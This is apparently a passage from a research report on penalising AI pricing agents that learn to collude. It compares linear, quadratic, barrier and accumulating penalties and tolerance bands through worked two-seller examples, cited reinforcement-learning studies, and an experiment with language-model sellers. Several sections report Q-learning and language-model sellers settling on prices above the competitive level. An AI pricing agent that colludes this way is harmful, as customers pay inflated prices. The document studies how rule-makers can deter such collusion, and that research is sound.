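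The rule-maker has to choose k in units of profit per unit of price, and profit depends on the size of the market. If the two-seller market had ten times as many customers, the critical slope for coordinating agents at a benchmark of 5 would be 30, and a penalty with k = 4 would lower their price only from 6.5 to 6.3. In the logit market, the critical slope at a correct benchmark is only about 0.42. A penalty with k = 1 is thus a third of the critical slope in the original two-seller market but more than twice the critical slope in the logit market.

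Applying the penalty per unit sold would make the critical rate independent of the number of customers. In the two-seller example with a correct benchmark, the critical rate for coordinating agents would be 0.5 per unit sold. The rate would still depend on cost and on how strongly customers respond to price, the same unknowns that make the benchmark uncertain.

These errors are linked and sometimes offset each other. In the earlier case of a stale benchmark, the demand intercept rises to 14 and the competitive price to 6 while the benchmark stays at 5. The critical slope for coordinating agents then doubles to 6, so a penalty with k = 4 no longer keeps them at 5. They charge 6, which happens to be the new competitive price. Competing agents have a critical slope of only 3, so the same penalty keeps them at 5, which is now too low.

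The obvious response to an unknown critical slope is to make k very large. Optimisation theory supports this with a result on exact penalties, which are finite penalties that reproduce a constraint exactly. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) gives a short proof that if a linear penalty on violations has a slope above the constrained problem's Lagrange multiplier λ*, the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions. The multiplier measures how much the best achievable reward would rise per unit by which the limit is relaxed.

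In the pricing example, λ* is the critical slope. Because k exceeds λ*, profit minus k(p − b) is less than profit minus λ*(p − b) for any price p above b. The second expression is highest at b, where it equals the profit under the cap, so no price above b can do better. A quadratic penalty has no such finite threshold because its slope at b is zero.

The proof assumes that the rate of gain never rises as the price goes up. This assumption can fail, for instance when a seller has a small group of loyal customers who would pay far more than everyone else. A small increase above b might then reduce profit while a large one raises it. In such a market, k must exceed the largest average gain per unit of price over any jump above b, which may be greater than the slope at b. A coarse set of prices lowers the k required. If coordinating agents at 5 can move only to 5.5, the jump adds 1.25 to profit,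 or 2.5 per unit of price, so any k above 2.5 stops them.

*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied the exact-penalty result to learning agents. The multiplier is usually unknown. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) describes the multiplier's upper bound as intractable to estimate and uses a fixed slope of 5, which worked across its tasks. No single slope would suit markets of different sizes unless the programmer first rescaled the profits.

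A very steep slope also has the weakness of a cap, because the price then follows the benchmark even when the benchmark is too low. It can disrupt learning as well. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, note that a large penalty weight can change an agent's parameters too much in one update, so they divide the combined objective by one plus the weight.

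### Adjusting the slope during training

*Exact Penalty Method for Variationally Coherent Stochastic Programming Problems* (2026) distinguishes between assuming a sufficient penalty value in advance and adjusting the value while solving the problem. Constrained reinforcement learning often takes the second approach. The programmer sets a limit, and the program adjusts the slope, here called the multiplier λ, until the agent meets the limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint.

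For a pricing agent with an average price limit of b, the program subtracts λ × (price − b) from the reward and regularly updates the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (average price − b)).

The multiplier rises when the average price is above b and falls when the price is below b, but it never goes below zero. The step size η sets how quickly the multiplier responds. In the two-seller example with a benchmark of 5, the multiplier settles at 3 for coordinating agents and at 0 for competing agents. The rule-maker does not need to know the profit scale, because training finds the critical slope.

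This method gives up the protection of a weak penalty. If the benchmark is 4, the multiplier rises to 5 for coordinating agents and to 3 for competing agents, and both groups end up charging 4. The final multiplier is also hard to interpret. A value of 3 could mean that coordinating agents face a correct benchmark or that competing agents face one that is too low by 1. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) add in *Position* that a multiplier that never stops growing often indicates a constraint the agent cannot satisfy. For a pricing agent, this would happen if the benchmark were below every price it could choose.

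Unlike the earlier linear penalty, the formula credits the agent for prices below the benchmark b. If b were 5 and λ were fixed at 4, coordinating agents would price at 4.5, and they would price at 5 only if λ were exactly 3. When the penalty applies only above the benchmark, any slope of 3 or more brings them to 5.

Ramirez and colleagues tested a penalty with such a credit in a classification task that required an average predicted probability of at least 70 percent for one class. None of the 20 fixed coefficients they tried hit the target. The 14 smallest gave at most 54 percent, and the six largest gave at least 75 percent. When the program adjusted the coefficient during training, 15 of 20 step sizes hit the target. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed coefficient, and they do not extend their criticism to penalties that apply only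 to violations.

They recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements, and penalties for soft preferences and for stand-in measures without a clear threshold. An uncertain competitive benchmark is arguably a stand-in measure. Enforcing it exactly with a multiplier would mean treating a rough estimate as a firm requirement.

### Oscillation

The multiplier adds up past violations, so it responds late. Suppose coordinating agents start at a price of 6.5 with a multiplier of 0 and a benchmark of 5. In each round they move a tenth of the way towards their best price, and η is 0.2. The multiplier reaches its correct value of 3 after about 12 rounds, but the price is still about 5.8, so the multiplier keeps rising. It peaks at about 4 as the price passes 5, and the price then drops to about 4.7 before recovering. Without the credit for low prices, a multiplier above 3 would do no harm, because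 any slope above 3 would hold the price at 5.

Stooke and colleagues observed overshoot or oscillation in most of their simulated robot tasks. A larger step size reduced the swings but eventually lowered the agents' reward, because the multiplier jumped between extremes. Their remedy, borrowed from the controllers in thermostats and motors, adds one term that responds to the current violation and another that responds to how fast the violation is growing. The first term damped most of the oscillation, and the second could prevent overshoot.

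Stooke and colleagues also accounted for the scale of the rewards, because if all rewards grow tenfold, the correct multiplier does too. They rescaled the penalty using the ratio of the reward's effect on the agent's parameters to the penalty's effect. Learning then proceeded almost identically when they multiplied or divided the rewards by ten. A firm could do the same for a pricing agent, but a regulator would need access to the learning program.

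*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,480 training runs on eight simulated robot tasks. The researchers compared the best fixed multiplier they could find with the basic update and with a version of the controller from Stooke and colleagues. The best multiplier varied greatly between tasks and limits, and no method was consistently best. In one navigation task with a cost limit of 25, the three methods had average costs of 25.5, 25.5 and 30.8, all above the limit. Results also varied widely between repeated runs, so a method that met the limit on average could still break it in a particular run. Spoor and colleagues tested only one controller setting, without the term for growing violations, so other settings might do better.

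Milosevic and colleagues compared adaptive multipliers with a penalty that had a preset coefficient and applied only above a threshold. The threshold stayed inside the permitted range and moved towards the limit as the agent did. The preset penalty kept average cost within the limit on six of eight robot tasks, while the basic multiplier did so on four and the controller version on five. A steep enough preset penalty can therefore compete with an adaptive one, although the moving threshold may explain part of the result.

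Firms that sell many products face a further difficulty because each product may need its own benchmark and multiplier. *LOCU* (2026) reports that when several constraints interacted in one task, only a narrow range of controller settings kept the agent steadily near its limits. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a separate multiplier for each situation, which a seller might want if its benchmark changed with demand. Learning these multipliers with a neural network makes the oscillation worse, so the paper adds a quadratic term to dampen it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) instead uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. This reduced oscillation in simulation but has not yet been tested on a real system.

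None of these studies involved sellers. Rival sellers adjust their strategy when the multiplier changes, unlike a robot's surroundings, so learning may be less stable in pricing than in these studies. Oscillation also does more harm if the agent learns while selling, because customers pay every price along the way. If it trains in a simulator, only the final price matters.

### Experiments with pricing agents

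The most direct test of a linear price penalty comes from Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*. They simulated two competing platforms that charge buyers and sellers separate prices, set by Q-learning agents. They subtracted a penalty from the reward in the learning formula. The penalty was a coefficient ρ times the sum of the amounts by which a platform's buyer and seller prices exceeded the two platforms' average price for each group.

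Chica and colleagues tested two markets in which users benefit from the presence of other users, on the same side in the first market and on the opposite side in the second. Without a penalty, the collusion index, which they calculate from profits, was above 0.7 in both. It fell sharply as the penalty coefficient ρ increased, reaching about 0.3 when ρ was roughly 0.2 in the first market and 0.3 in the second. At higher values of ρ, up to 2, the index fell below zero in some cases, meaning that the platforms earned less than they would under competition.

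An index of 0.3 is roughly what the same agents reached without a penalty in a market where users did not benefit from each other. The researchers offer it as one possible target, though it is not the competitive level. They call the penalty a "very basic approach" and stress that the right coefficient depends on the market.

Penalty coefficients of 0.2 and 0.3 are substantial because profits in this model are small. Each side has one unit of users, so when two equal platforms both raise a price by 1, each gains at most about 0.5 in profit on that side. But a platform that raises its price by 1 also raises the two-platform average by 0.5, so its penalty rises by only half the coefficient. A weakness of using the average as a benchmark is that the penalty is zero whenever both platforms charge the same price, even a monopoly price.

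The experiment is weak evidence for the critical slope. The penalty falls only on the more expensive platform, so it may work by discouraging either agent from raising its price first. The agents also gave very little weight to the future, with a discount factor of 0.05 compared with 0.95 in the study by Calvano and colleagues. The results do show that a linear penalty in the reward can greatly change what Q-learning agents learn, and that too large a coefficient can push profits below the competitive level.

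Sivachandran and Paleja also found that the effect of penalizing retaliation depended on the penalty's strength. In the standard logit market, the profit-based index was 0.88 without intervention. A coefficient of 0.05 made little difference, 0.1 reduced the index partially, and 0.2 and 0.5 brought it close to zero. This may be because of how the penalty compares with the gain from collusion. By the logit formula, moving from the competitive to the monopoly price raises each seller's profit by about 0.11 per period. The retaliation measure runs from 0 to 1, so the penalty is always smaller than that gain with a coefficient of 0.05, but can be nearly twice as large with a coefficient of 0.2.

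At a coefficient of 0.2, the penalty only partly reduced collusion until the researchers also gave the agents invented experiences in which a price cut went unpunished. With three sellers, the combined method needed a coefficient of 0.5 to bring the index close to zero. Their proof that a strong enough penalty removes punishment strategies covers only two sellers, and the required strength grows in proportion to the range of possible profits. A regulator targeting retaliation would therefore still need to know the scale of the sellers' profits.

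## Convex and accumulating penalties

Unlike a linear penalty, a convex penalty is small when a price is slightly above the benchmark and rises at an increasing rate as the price goes higher. With this penalty, agents set prices between the benchmark and what they would otherwise charge, so only part of an error in the benchmark affects the prices buyers pay. The drawback is that coordinating agents always keep some of their overcharge.

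### The response to a quadratic penalty

Let the penalty be (k/2) × (p − b)² for prices above b, which is the quadratic rule defined earlier with h = k/2. Its slope is k(p − b), so k sets how fast the charge for a further price increase grows. Coordinating agents in the two-seller example gain 13 − 2p from a small increase and stop where the gain equals this slope:

13 − 2p = k(p − b), which gives p = (13 + kb)/(2 + k).

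The result is a weighted average of the monopoly price, 6.5, with weight 2, and the benchmark, with weight k. For competing agents the condition is 15 − 3p = k(p − b), so p = (15 + kb)/(3 + k), a weighted average of the competitive price, 5, and the benchmark. This formula applies only when the benchmark is below 5. At higher benchmarks, competing agents charge 5 and incur no penalty.

| k | Coordinating, b = 4 | Coordinating, b = 5 | Coordinating, b = 6 | Competing, b = 4 |
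|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.67 | 6 | 6.33 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 4.83 | 5.5 | 6.17 | 4.43 |
| 10 | 4.42 | 5.25 | 6.08 | 4.23 |
| 28 | 4.17 | 5.1 | 6.03 | 4.10 |
| hard cap | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

With a quadratic penalty and k = 4, coordinating agents charge 5.5 even when the benchmark is correct, a third of the way from 5 to the monopoly price. A linear penalty steeper than the critical slope would hold them at 5, but a quadratic penalty doesn't for any finite k, because raising the price slightly above b adds almost no penalty while profit increases at a rate of 3.

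An error of 1 in the benchmark moves the coordinating agents' price by k/(2 + k), or two thirds when k = 4. When the benchmark is correct, these agents keep 2/(2 + k) of the collusive markup. The two fractions add up to one, so a rule-maker can reduce one only by increasing the other. If the benchmark is too low, it lowers competing agents' price by k/(3 + k) of the error, or 57 percent when k = 4.

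A linear penalty with a slope of 2 is a fair comparison for the quadratic one because both leave coordinating agents at 5.5 when the benchmark is correct. If the benchmark is slightly too low, at 4.8, competing agents charge 4.8 under the linear penalty and 4.89 under the quadratic one. If it is far too low, at 1, they charge 4.33 and 2.71 respectively, because the quadratic penalty gets steeper as the price moves further from the benchmark. At 2.71, a seller earns 5.92 and incurs a penalty of 5.88. If a regulator collected that penalty as a fine, the seller would have almost nothing left.

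A quadratic penalty also does not force prices to cluster at any point. Suppose several pairs of coordinating sellers face a benchmark of 5 and have unit costs between 0 and 3. Under a linear penalty with slope 4, every pair charges exactly 5. Under the quadratic penalty with k = 4, a pair with cost c charges (31 + c)/6, so prices range from 5.17 to 5.67. A cluster at the benchmark under the quadratic penalty would need another cause, such as a coarse set of available prices.

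Economists have long recommended similar rules for regulators who do not know firms' costs. Weitzman (1978), in *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation*, found that when costs and benefits are uncertain and marginal costs and benefits are roughly linear, the best reward for a firm's output combines a fixed price per unit with a quadratic penalty for missing a target. An arbitrarily large penalty weight would be best only if the target were certain to be right. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, found that under particular conditions the best pollution charge has a marginal rate that rises linearly, which makes the total charge quadratic.

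Neither model involves collusion, but the two-seller example gives a similar result. If the benchmark is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, a k of 4.5 keeps coordinating agents' prices closest to 5, measured by average squared distance. If the error is only 0.5 either way, the best k is 18. Competing agents need no penalty, so a rule-maker unsure whether the agents will coordinate or compete would choose a smaller k.

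### Steep penalties and learning

Raising k brings the best price closer to the benchmark b but can make it harder for an agent to find. Suppose coordinating agents repeatedly change their common price by a tenth of the slope of the shaped reward. Above b, that slope changes by 2 + k per unit of price, so each step multiplies the distance from the best price by 1 − (2 + k)/10. With k = 4, the distance shrinks by 60 percent per step. With k above 18, each step moves the price further from the best price. If k is 28 and b is 5, the first step from 6.5 takes the price down to 2.3. The price then climbs back and keeps bouncing between about 4.7 and 5.3, never settling at the best price of 5.1. Smaller steps would prevent this but would slow learning below the benchmark, where the slope is gentle.

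*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) addresses this problem in robot control by scaling the correction to the steepness of the constraint. It adds a quadratic term to an adaptive multiplier like those used with linear penalties. This term speeds up the return to the permitted range and vanishes once the agent is inside it, so it does not change the final solution. In the pricing example, coordinating agents would therefore not overshoot a correct benchmark, but any error in the benchmark would still be fully reflected in the price, as it is with the multiplier alone.

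Steep penalties pose less risk to agents that store a separate value for each action than to agents that use neural networks, where one extreme reward also shifts the estimates for other actions. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) notes that theory favours the highest possible penalty for unsafe behaviour, but that too high a penalty may cause numerical instability in such networks. In *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents succeeded about 93 percent of the time on three simulated tasks when two penalty coefficients in the training objective were 2.5. Raising the coefficients to 10 cut success to 13 percent or less on every task. Lowering them to 1 also reduced success, to 72 and 60 percent on two of the tasks.

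Steepness does not always cause instability. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) varied the stiffness of a penalty that grows with the violation. After a million training steps, the average score was 57.5 with a stiffness of 0.1 and 47.6 with a stiffness of 1. After three million steps, the score with the softer penalty had fallen to 43.9, while learning with the stiffer penalty was slow at first but stable. A short trial of a pricing agent could therefore lead developers to choose a penalty that fails later.

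The closest comparison of penalty shapes with several learning agents comes from a study of electricity grids, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (2021). Wang, Xu and colleagues trained agents to keep voltages within 5 percent of a reference value while wasting little power. They tested seven learning algorithms with a linear penalty, a quadratic penalty, and a bowl-shaped penalty that is gentle near the reference and steep outside the permitted range.

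With 6 and 22 agents, the linear penalty kept voltages in range most often and the quadratic penalty did worst. With 38 agents, the quadratic penalty did best on both voltage and power loss. Wang and colleagues suggest that gentler slopes help many agents adapt to each other. These agents shared one reward, unlike rival sellers, so the ranking may not apply to pricing. But the experiment shows that the shape of a penalty can change what agents learn even when the goal stays the same.

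Simulator errors can make it harder for an agent to learn from a reward with a sudden jump. In *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a jump in the reward near the minimum voltage disrupted learning when agents trained on an approximate model of the grid, but not when they trained on the full simulator. The researchers replaced the jump with a smooth penalty. A firm that trains a pricing agent on an estimated demand curve has a similar reason to prefer a smooth penalty.

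### Barrier penalties

A barrier penalty begins below the limit and grows without bound as the agent approaches it. The usual form is logarithmic. For a pricing agent with a limit at b, the shaped reward would be

profit + m × log(b − p),

where m sets the strength. The added term falls ever faster as p approaches b. *IPO* (2019) uses such a term, divided by a constant t, to keep a learning agent's expected cost below a limit. A larger t, equivalent to a smaller m, brings the rule closer to a hard constraint.

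A logarithmic barrier is attractive because an agent can learn without crossing the limit. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) uses one so that the agent approaches its best permitted behaviour from inside the limit. The method needs neither clipping nor an adaptive multiplier. If a seller used it to learn while trading, customers would not pay more than b during learning, as long as the agent's steps were small enough.

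Barriers also penalise prices that comply with the rule. With m = 0.3, coordinating agents charge 3.94, 4.91 and 5.79 at benchmarks of 4, 5 and 6, slightly less than under a hard cap. Competing agents charge 3.91, 4.68 and 4.91. Compared with a cap at the correct benchmark of 5, the barrier lowers competing agents' price by 0.32 and coordinating agents' price by only 0.09. Even a weak penalty lowers the price of competing agents at 5 because they have nothing to gain from charging more, whereas coordinating agents would still profit from a higher price.

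A moving benchmark can also leave the logarithm undefined. If b falls from 6 to 5 while the price is 5.8, the agent receives no usable signal. *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* (2021) instead uses one divided by the squared distance from the limit. This expression is defined on both sides of the limit, but beyond the limit it shrinks as the violation grows. If b is 5, a seller pricing at 5.1 would incur a hundred times the penalty of a seller pricing at 6. A pricing rule of this kind would need a separate penalty for prices above b.

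### Damages that build up over time

Quadratic and barrier penalties depend only on the current price. Competition law often works differently, since damages for price-fixing grow with the overcharge and with the time it lasts. Harrington (2005), in *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority*, models a cartel whose potential damages evolve as

damages now = β × damages last period + γ × current overcharge.

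Here β is below 1 because old overcharges become harder to prove, and γ is the multiple of the harm that a court awards. The overcharge is the gap between the cartel price and the price without a cartel, multiplied by the quantity sold. The chance of detection in each period rises with the size of price changes. A detected cartel pays its accumulated damages plus a fixed fine.

The cartel raises its price gradually to avoid suspicion until it reaches a steady level. If the only penalty is a fixed fine, that level is the monopoly price. Once the price is steady, a tiny increase has no first-order effect on the chance of detection, and the fine is the same at every price. The fine therefore gives the cartel no reason to charge slightly less, although a large enough fine can stop the cartel from forming. Damages lower the steady price because each price increase adds to what the cartel would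 owe if caught. They lower it further when the evidence fades more slowly.

The result on fines depends on how detection works. If high prices, and not just price changes, attract suspicion, a fixed fine lowers the steady price, though Harrington expects the effect to be small when price changes are the main trigger. The model also assumes a cartel that understands the penalties and plans ahead, whereas a learning agent has to discover the penalties from its rewards.

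Harrington's most surprising result is that a lower benchmark makes the cartel charge more. In the two-seller example, suppose each unit of current overcharge adds 0.2 to expected damages, allowing for detection, fading evidence and delay. Coordinating agents then maximise (p − 2)(11 − p) − 0.2(p − b)(11 − p) at prices above b. They charge 6.25, 6.125 and 6 at benchmarks of 4, 5 and 6. A benchmark that is too low therefore raises the price slightly, whereas under a quadratic penalty it lowers the price.

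This happens because these damages depend on the number of units sold. If the benchmark equalled the unit cost of 2, damages would take a fifth of profit at every price, so the monopoly price would remain the most profitable. Raising the benchmark exempts part of the margin on each unit, which rewards the sellers for selling more units at a lower price, and lowering it removes that reward.

Harrington finds that the effect reverses when the calculation mainly uses the quantity that would have sold at the benchmark price. When the example uses that quantity, coordinating agents charge 5.8, 5.9 and 6. A rule-maker who wants a stricter benchmark to lower prices should therefore not multiply the overcharge by current sales.

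Katsoulacos, Motchenkova and Ulph (2014), in *Penalizing Cartels*, compare four bases for cartel penalties in a model of firms selling an identical product. A penalty based on the overcharge times competitive output lowers the cartel price. Fixed penalties and penalties on profit leave it at the monopoly level, and penalties on revenue raise it above that level. In the two-seller example, a charge of 10 percent of revenue would push coordinating agents' price from 6.5 to 6.61, because the charge takes a share of revenue without deducting costs.

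European and American guidelines nevertheless start from the cartel's sales, perhaps partly for practical reasons. *Penalizing on the Basis of the Severity of the Offence*, a later paper by the same three economists, acknowledges that critics of overcharge penalties point to legal uncertainty and high implementation costs. Those costs include estimating the price without a cartel, which is the competitive benchmark.

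### An accumulating penalty on language-model sellers

Garra adapted Harrington's damages to sellers run by DeepSeek-V3.1, a low-cost language model. Two sellers competed in the logit market for 300 periods. Before setting its price in each period, a seller saw up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The instructions came in two versions, both from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), which had found that small changes in wording could raise or lower prices. Both versions told the seller to maximise long-run profit. One warned against actions that undermine profitability, while the other encouraged risky experiments and added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

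The penalty was the probability of detection multiplied by the seller's accumulated overcharge. In each period, the accumulated amount kept 90 percent of its previous value and gained 0.15 times the new overcharge, measured as the price above the Nash price times units sold. From period 25 onwards, the detection probability was

0.02 + 0.8 × max(0, average index − 0.2) + 0.5 × latest rise in the index,

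up to a maximum of 1. The index is the collusion index of the two sellers' average price, and its average covers the last 25 periods. Garra subtracted the expected penalty every period instead of drawing random fines, and did not tell the sellers the formula.

| Condition | Index, "protect profitability" prompt | Runs above the Nash price | Index, "undercutting" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.569 | 7 of 7 | −0.166 |
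| Warning about a regulator | 0.242 | 6 of 7 | −0.044 |
| Accumulating penalty | 0.080 | 3 of 7 | −0.091 |

These figures cover the last 50 periods. Under the first prompt, the penalty lowered the average price from 1.73 to 1.51, close to the Nash price of 1.47. A warning in the prompt, with no change to profits, achieved about two thirds of that reduction. Under the second prompt, prices were already slightly below the Nash price and the penalty changed little, as it should when there is no overcharge to penalise. Adding a third seller with random prices near the Nash price lowered prices further than the penalty did, but it also changed the market.

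The sellers apparently responded to profit without recognising a regulator. Garra searched their notes for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found mostly remarks about losing sales to a cheaper rival. One common theme under the first prompt was keeping coordination stable around 1.47, roughly the competitive price.

The size of the fall is hard to explain by incentives alone. Under Garra's formulas, two sellers that held a common price for a long time would earn most after penalties at an index of about 0.4, where each would keep about 26.9 per period, compared with 22.3 at the Nash price. Sellers that coordinated perfectly would therefore have stayed well above 0.08. Undercutting, or the difficulty of learning from a changing penalty, may explain part of the fall.

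Accumulation makes that learning harder because the penalty outlasts the overcharge. Suppose both sellers have charged the monopoly price long enough for the penalty to level off. Each earns 33.7 and loses 16.3 to the penalty, which leaves a reward of 17.4. If both cut to the Nash price, profit drops to 22.3 but the penalty drops only to 14.0, so the reward falls to 8.3. It takes eight periods at the lower price for each seller's reward to exceed its level before the cut. A language model with 100 periods of history could detect this delayed improvement, but a Q-learning agent that remembers only the last pair of prices might learn to avoid the cut.

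The results are preliminary because the experiment used one language model and seven runs per condition. The significance tests compare the two prompts within each condition, not sellers with and without the penalty. Under the penalty, the difference between prompts was no longer statistically significant, but a gap of 0.17 in the index remained. A real difference of that size could easily go undetected with only seven runs per condition. Garra chose the constants by judgement and did not test alternatives.

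The simulated regulator knew the true Nash price and used it to calculate both the overcharge and the probability of detection, so the study does not test benchmark error. The formulas suggest that setting the benchmark too low would have a different effect from setting it too high. If the regulator had set it at 1.35, about 0.12 too low, sellers at the true Nash price would have lost only about 1 percent of their profit, because detection stays unlikely until the average index exceeds 0.2. If it had set the benchmark at 1.60, about 0.13 too high, a steady price of 1.58, the average under the warning alone, would have incurred no penalty.

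## Tolerance bands and soft caps

A rule-maker who doubts the benchmark can add a tolerance band, which raises the threshold from b to b + w. The band protects sellers when the benchmark is too low, but it also lets coordinating agents charge more whenever a threshold of b would have constrained their prices.

### Choosing the width

Suppose a hard cap is set at b + w, the benchmark plus the tolerance. In the two-seller example, where the competitive price is 5, a benchmark error of e puts the cap at 5 + e + w. If e is below −w, the cap is below the competitive price, and competing and coordinating agents both charge too little. If e is above −w, competing agents charge 5 and the cap does not affect them. Coordinating agents charge the cap or 6.5, whichever is lower.

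Let L be the harm from each unit of price below the competitive level, H the harm from each unit above it, and φ the probability that the sellers coordinate. While the limit stays at or below 6.5, a slightly wider band reduces the first harm at a rate of L × P(e < −w) and adds to the second at a rate of φH × P(e > −w). The best width makes the two rates equal:

P(e < −w) = φH / (L + φH).

The left side is the chance of wrongly punishing a competitive seller. A rule-maker should accept a higher chance of this error when coordination is common, and a lower one when low prices do more damage, for instance by driving sellers out of the market.

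Suppose the error e is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, the two harms are equal, and one in three pairs of sellers coordinates. The right side is then 1/4. The chance that e is below −w is (1 − w)/2, so the best width is 0.5. If a price that is off by 1 does one unit of harm, a band of this width reduces the average harm from 0.33 to 0.25.

The best band width is proportional to the spread of the error. If the error lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the best width is 0.25. If low prices are three times as harmful as high ones, the best width for the original spread is about 0.8. If every pair coordinates and low and high prices are equally harmful, the best width is zero.

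A tolerance band guards against a benchmark that is too low, so it is the wrong correction for one that is usually too high. If the error lies between 0 and 2, the formula gives a width of −0.5, which places the limit below the estimate. If a regulator has estimated demand from collusive prices, its benchmark is near the monopoly price, and adding a margin would raise a limit that is already too high.

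### What the margin costs

With a band of 0.5 and a firm limit at its edge, the two-seller example gives these prices:

| Benchmark | Coordinating agents, no band | Coordinating agents, band of 0.5 | Competing agents, no band | Competing agents, band of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.5 | 5 | 5 |

The band raises the coordinating agents' price by its full width at all three benchmarks. It changes the competing agents' price only at a benchmark of 4, where each seller earns 16.25 instead of 14. A firm with fixed expenses of 15 can therefore stay in business. At a benchmark of 6, the limit reaches the monopoly price, so the rule has no effect.

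A linear penalty with a slope of 4 that starts at the edge of the band gives the same six prices as the firm limit. With a slope of 2, the band raises coordinating agents' prices less. At benchmarks of 4 and 5, they charge 5.5 with or without the band, which starts the penalty 0.5 higher. Their price rises only at a benchmark of 6, from 6 to 6.5. For competing agents facing a benchmark of 4, the band raises the price from 4.33 to 4.5. A gentle slope already gives some protection against a low benchmark, so a rule-maker who uses one has less need for a band.

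### Kinks and notches at the edge

A linear penalty changes only the slope of the reward at the edge of the tolerance band (a kink), so moving the benchmark moves the price gradually or not at all. A fixed fine makes the reward drop at the edge (a notch). Because the fine is the same at every price above the band, coordinating agents that leave the band have no reason to stop before 6.5.

At a common price p, each coordinating agent earns 20.25 − (6.5 − p)². The gain from leaving the edge is thus the square of its distance from 6.5. With a band of 0.5 and a fine of 3, the results are:

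| Benchmark | Edge of the band | Gain from leaving | Coordinating agents' price | Competing agents' price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 1 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 | 5 |

At benchmarks of 5 and 6, the fine exceeds the gain from leaving the tolerance band, so the agents price at its edge. At a benchmark of 4, the gain exceeds the fine, so they charge the monopoly price of 6.5 and pay the fine. As the benchmark falls past about 4.27, the price that coordinating agents charge jumps from about 4.77 to 6.5. A notch can therefore fail abruptly when the benchmark estimate is too low.

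At a benchmark of 4, the fine also restrains competing agents rather than coordinating ones. A competing agent whose rival charges 4.5 would gain only 0.28 by raising its price to its best reply of 4.875, far less than the fine of 3. Competing agents therefore stay half a unit below the competitive price, while coordinating agents charge the monopoly price.

With a larger fine, the failure begins at a lower benchmark. A fine above 4 keeps coordinating agents at the edge when the benchmark is 4, but a benchmark of 3 requires a fine above 9. The fine also has to match the scale of the sellers' profits, as the slope of a linear penalty does.

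The jump may also be hard for a learning agent to find. With a benchmark of 4 and a fine of 3, agents that all charge the same price between 4.5 and 5.5 earn a lower reward than they would at 4.5. If they raised their prices together in small steps, their reward would fall and they might turn back. Agents that try prices across the whole range could find the higher reward at 6.5.

Suppose a rule resets any price above b + w to b instead of fining the seller. With a benchmark of 4 and a band of 0.5, coordinating agents that price above the edge of 4.5 are reset to 4 and earn 14, instead of the 16.25 they would earn at the edge. The reward drops past the edge, as it does under a fine, but the agents cannot make up for the drop by charging more. They therefore do best by staying at the edge, however low the benchmark is. Electricity markets in New York and New England use a rule of this kind.

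### Automated mitigation in electricity markets

In US wholesale electricity markets, companies name a price for the power from each of their plants, and a system operator accepts the cheapest offers that meet demand. The most expensive accepted offer sets the price that all accepted sellers receive, although prices differ between places when transmission lines are full. A company with several plants can gain by offering power from one of them at a very high price. If the operator needs that plant, the high offer raises the price the company receives for power from its other plants.

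*Strategic bid response under automated market power mitigation in electricity markets* (Fusar Bassini, Adelowo and colleagues, 2025) traces automated mitigation to New York in 1999 and counts six US operators that now use it. Before setting the price, the operator uses software to check offers and overwrite those that fail. The benchmark is the reference level, an estimate of what one generating unit would offer under competition. The operator derives it from the unit's accepted past offers, past market prices or estimated costs, so a company can influence some reference levels through its own offers. The company also knows the reference level for each of its units.

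ISO-NE's *Market Monitoring, Reporting and Market Power Mitigation* (2025) describes the procedure for New England. The operator first applies a structural screen for conditions that give a company market power. A company is pivotal if the other companies' plants cannot meet demand and reserve needs without it. A separate screen identifies plants in areas that cannot import enough cheap power because a transmission line is full.

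If the screen finds such conditions, the operator applies a conduct test, which compares each offer with the unit's reference level plus a tolerance. For a pivotal supplier, the tolerance is 300 percent of the reference level or $100 per megawatt-hour (MWh), whichever is lower. A unit with a reference level of $40 can therefore offer up to $140. Offers below $25 are exempt.

An offer that fails the conduct test then goes through an impact test. The software calculates the market price twice, once with the offers as submitted and once with the failing offers lowered to their reference levels. A pivotal supplier's offer fails the impact test if it raises the price by more than 200 percent or $100, whichever is lower. Suppose the unit offers $150 and sets the market price, which would have been $60 if the offer had been at its reference level. The offer fails the conduct test but raises the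 price by only $90, so the operator lets it stand.

If an offer fails both tests, the operator lowers every price in it to the reference level, including the fees for starting the plant and keeping it running. In the real-time market, the lower prices stay in place until the company has gone a full hour without being pivotal. Because prices drop to the reference level rather than to the edge of the tolerance, a company that exceeds the tolerance by a dollar can lose much more than a dollar per MWh. Fusar Bassini and colleagues call this combination a "price-cap-and-penalty" regulation.

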